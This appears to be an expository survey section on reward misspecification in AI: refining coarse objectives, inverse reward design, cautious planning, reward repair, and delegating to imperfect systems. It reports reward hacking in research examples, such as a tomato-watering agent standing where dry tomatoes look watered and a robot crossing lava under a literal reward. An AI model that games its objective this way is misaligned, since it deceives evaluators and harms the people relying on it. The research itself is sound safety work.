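*Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* (2013) gives a method for deciding whether to refine a model before acting. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible values of each act's expected utility after refinement, and compares refining first with acting immediately. The agent can also use the method to decide how much effort to spend on refinement.

### What refining may cost

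London and Mohseni also consider a series of refinements that each cost the same amount, with expected gains that shrink toward zero. The best policy is to continue as long as the next gain is at least as large as the cost. In the example, the agent should refine only if doing so costs less than 1.5. (At exactly 1.5 it makes no difference.)

The rule relies on each refinement gaining less than the one before. If each refinement lowers the agent's utility by 0.5 and the first two would raise it by 0.2 and 2, an agent following the rule stops at once, although doing both would leave it 1.2 better off. Gains can easily grow like this when a distinction is useful only in combination with another.

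London and Mohseni extend the idea to conflicts between values and between people. An agent torn between honesty and compassion may find a version of an act that is best by both standards, and then it doesn't have to weigh one against the other. The theorem adds little to its assumption that the agent gives some probability to finding such a version. Refining can also help people who bargain, as it helped the arborist and the baker. However, the proof of that result relies on the claim that neither party's share under Nash's bargaining solution ever falls when more agreements become possible, which is false in general.

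### When the coarse number is biased

The reflection principle requires the coarse number to be an unbiased estimate of the value the agent would assign after refining. The delivery robot's score of 9.5 for the fast route falls far short of this requirement, since the route is really worth −1.9. Refining is still well worthwhile, because it moves the robot to the slow route. But the theorem does not establish this, and the robot cannot calculate the gain from its own objective. It treats 10 as the exact value of every delivery, so it expects to learn nothing by splitting deliveries and would not give up any value to do so.

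Selecting the highest estimate can also introduce bias, even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose two acts are both worth 6, and each score is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The higher score is 7 three-quarters of the time and 5 otherwise, so it averages 6.5. With ten such acts, the highest score averages almost 7. An agent can correct for this by discounting high scores. If it takes them at face value, it will get less than it expects on average and underestimate the value of refining its estimates.

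### Treating the written reward as evidence

A system would have a reason to refine if it treated its written objective as evidence about the true one. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed a way to do this. They assume that designers test a reward in some training environment and tend to choose one that leads to good behavior *there*. In symbols,

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto \exp\bigl(\beta\,w^*\!\cdot\tilde\phi\bigr)$$

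Here w̃ is the list of weights the designer wrote for the features of a situation, w* is the list of true weights, and M̃ is the training environment. The list φ̃ gives the average amount of each feature the system encounters when it follows the written reward in training. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The system uses Bayes' rule to infer probabilities for the true weights from the written ones.

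Suppose the training environment contains no lava. A true reward that penalizes lava then explains the designer's choice of written reward exactly as well as one that ignores it, because lava makes no difference in training. The written reward may give lava a weight of zero, but the system can't infer from this whether the true reward penalizes lava.

The same reasoning helps the delivery robot if its designer tested it only on parcels that cannot break. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a broken parcel being worth 10 or −20.

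| Route | If a broken parcel is worth 10 | If it is worth −20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 9.5 | −1.9 | 3.8 |
| Slow | 8 | 7.52 | 7.76 |

The robot now takes the slow route. If it asked the designer first, it could take the better route in each case, for an average of (9.5 + 7.52)/2 = 8.51. Asking is therefore worth up to 0.75, even though chance decides whether a parcel breaks. The averages satisfy the reflection principle automatically, but they are only as good as the robot's list of possible values. If that list included nothing below 10, the robot would take the fast route and see no reason to ask.

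Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on small grid maps. The designer wrote a reward for dirt, grass and a target, and the robot then faced maps with 5% lava. A robot that took the reward literally tended to go through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design and planned cautiously mostly avoided it. This worked even when the robot had no lava detector and the reward depended on raw sensor readings.

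All the methods did much worse when the robot first classified each square as dirt, grass or target and the reward depended on the label. A lava square could then count as a target. This version is the closest to a coarse objective. Once lava and a real target share a label, uncertainty about the label's value cannot help the robot tell them apart. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that the method needs something close to the true reward among the possibilities it considers.

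### How cautious to be

A system that maximizes its *expected* reward acts as if the average of the possible rewards were certain. That was enough for the delivery robot, but it can lead a system to gamble. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent is unsure about the reward for one tile, with an initial estimate of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. If the agent goes by the average, it takes a shortcut through the tile, which scores 8.0 against 5.2 for going around. If it subtracts two standard deviations from the average, the shortcut scores 2.7, and the agent goes around.

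Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot draw a sample of possible true rewards and plan for the worst of them. Taking the worst reward separately at each step worked better than choosing one worst reward for the whole path. A small sample is likely to include a low value for each kind of terrain, but less likely to include a single reward that gives every kind a low value.

Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point. If one of two actions has a value of 0 under every sampled reward, the robot will choose it unless the other action is better under all of them. Moving the zero to the other action could reverse the choice. In these tests, comparing each path with the robot's usual behavior in training worked best.

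The robot's caution applies to anything new, so it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the better remedy.

Training against many possible rewards, as in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, improved worst-case reward in five test environments. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, the worst case depends on only a few of them, so a designer can see where the system is most vulnerable.

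### Learning what to ask

Designers can reduce the uncertainty by writing a separate reward for each of several environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the robot treats these rewards as independent evidence about a single true reward. The choice of environments matters because even unlimited feedback in one can leave the reward ambiguous in another, as *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows. In its example, a reward learned on one map can fail on a second, but a reward learned on the second works on both.

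*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks for gaps in what people have shown a robot. If a person cares about a feature and controls it, the feature should vary little across demonstrations. When a feature varies widely, the robot asks for a demonstration aimed at it. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, this recovered the reward significantly better than random questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same signal to choose which comparisons to show people. Both methods need the feature to be on the robot's list of features. The feature must also have had a chance to vary. If lava never appears in a demonstration, it doesn't vary, so the robot would not ask about it.

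Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward works well in training, which is often untrue. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, drop this assumption and learn a correction to the written reward:

1. They train a system on the written reward plus the correction, which starts at zero.
2. An evaluator compares its behavior with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers.
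3. They adjust the correction to fit the evaluator's preferences, and repeat.

If the evaluator prefers behavior that the written reward scored lower, the method mainly reduces the reward for the rejected behavior. Because the correction can depend on the action as well as the state, the method could learn a lower value for deliveries by the fast route even if the robot's states did not record breakage, as Jeffrey's rule allows.

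This method can find omissions that nobody thought of, because training pushes the system toward situations where the written reward is too high. But it finds them by letting the system exploit them, so the training should take place in a simulation. The method matched or beat every alternative tested on four tasks: traffic, pandemic policy, insulin and watering tomatoes. But further training on the repaired insulin reward eventually made the results worse.

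The evaluators were also simulated, with preferences based on the true reward. In the tomato task, the agent can stand in a place from which dry tomatoes look watered. The simulated evaluator's preferences still reflected which tomatoes were actually watered, but a person who saw only what the agent saw might not be able to tell.

### Unfamiliar states

A system can also respond to an unfamiliar state without estimating its reward. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), an agent takes the action its default policy picks if the current state is close enough to a recorded state with that action, and otherwise asks a mentor. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025), the agent has no mentor. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives at most 1 and can give an arbitrarily negative reward, so the agent abstains when its input looks unfamiliar.

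*GIFT*, a method for robots, does nearly the opposite. A language model uses examples of preferred and rejected behavior to infer what a person wants, and the robot treats each new state like a training state that is equivalent for that purpose. In four simulated tasks with over 50 new objects, this worked better than matching states by appearance or general meaning.

All three methods depend on how they measure similarity. If a robot records only a parcel's address and weight, a cracked vial looks the same as an intact one. The first two systems would treat the cracked vial as familiar and carry on. *GIFT* in effect merges each new state into an existing cell, so it gives the right reward only if the inferred purpose covers whatever makes the new state different.

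### Trusting an imperfect system with a particular task

Sometimes refining the description takes more effort than it is worth, and the designer has to decide whether to use the system as it is. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, argue that this decision depends on how accurate the system's beliefs are, how well its values match those of the person delegating, and its *reach*, meaning which options it has.

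Herrmann and colleagues prove that, given a rich enough set of acts, handing over *every* possible decision to a system is rational only if the person would agree with the system's ranking of acts after learning its beliefs and values. This condition is very demanding because a single reversal in the ranking violates it, so no system with a seriously coarse objective could meet it.

Handing over only one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose some parcels hold socks, which can't break, and the rest hold medicine, where a broken delivery is worth −20. The coarse robot takes the fast route with everything. Compared with sending everything by the slow route, this gains 1.5 on each parcel of socks and loses 9.42 on each parcel of medicine. If the designer can separate the parcels, the robot should carry only the socks. Otherwise, using the robot is better than the slow route only if more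 than about 86% of the parcels are socks.

Better information can make up for different values. In one of the paper's examples, a box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. Opening it would lose the owner $12.50 on average, so the owner leaves it shut. An expert can rule out one of the three amounts that aren't in the box, but judges each amount by its square root, so that a loss of $400 counts as −20 and a gain of $100 as 10. Letting the expert decide earns the owner about $23 on average.

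The paper then adds a $50 fee and still recommends delegating. This is a mistake because the owner now expects to lose money. The error comes from a score that counts avoided losses as gains. The fee makes every box worse, so the expert gets more credit for leaving boxes shut. Comparing expected payoffs directly is safer.

An expert with greater reach can get better results than a person with the same beliefs and values. In another example, a person who can open three boxes averages 0.67 per decision, while an expert who can also open two better boxes averages 1.9. The person could therefore accept an expert with somewhat different values and still do better than by choosing alone. But a system with more options may also have more ways to do harm, and a coarse objective may not penalize them.

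A designer can limit what a system does and sees instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a designer who delegates a risky decision, such as whom to treat, to an AI with unknown values. The designer can restrict how often the AI treats people and how much its inputs reveal. The best restrictions on inputs are lopsided. For example, they might let the AI learn who is likely to benefit but not who is likely to be harmed. Withholding information would have helped with the chute robot, which did harm only once it could recognize glass.
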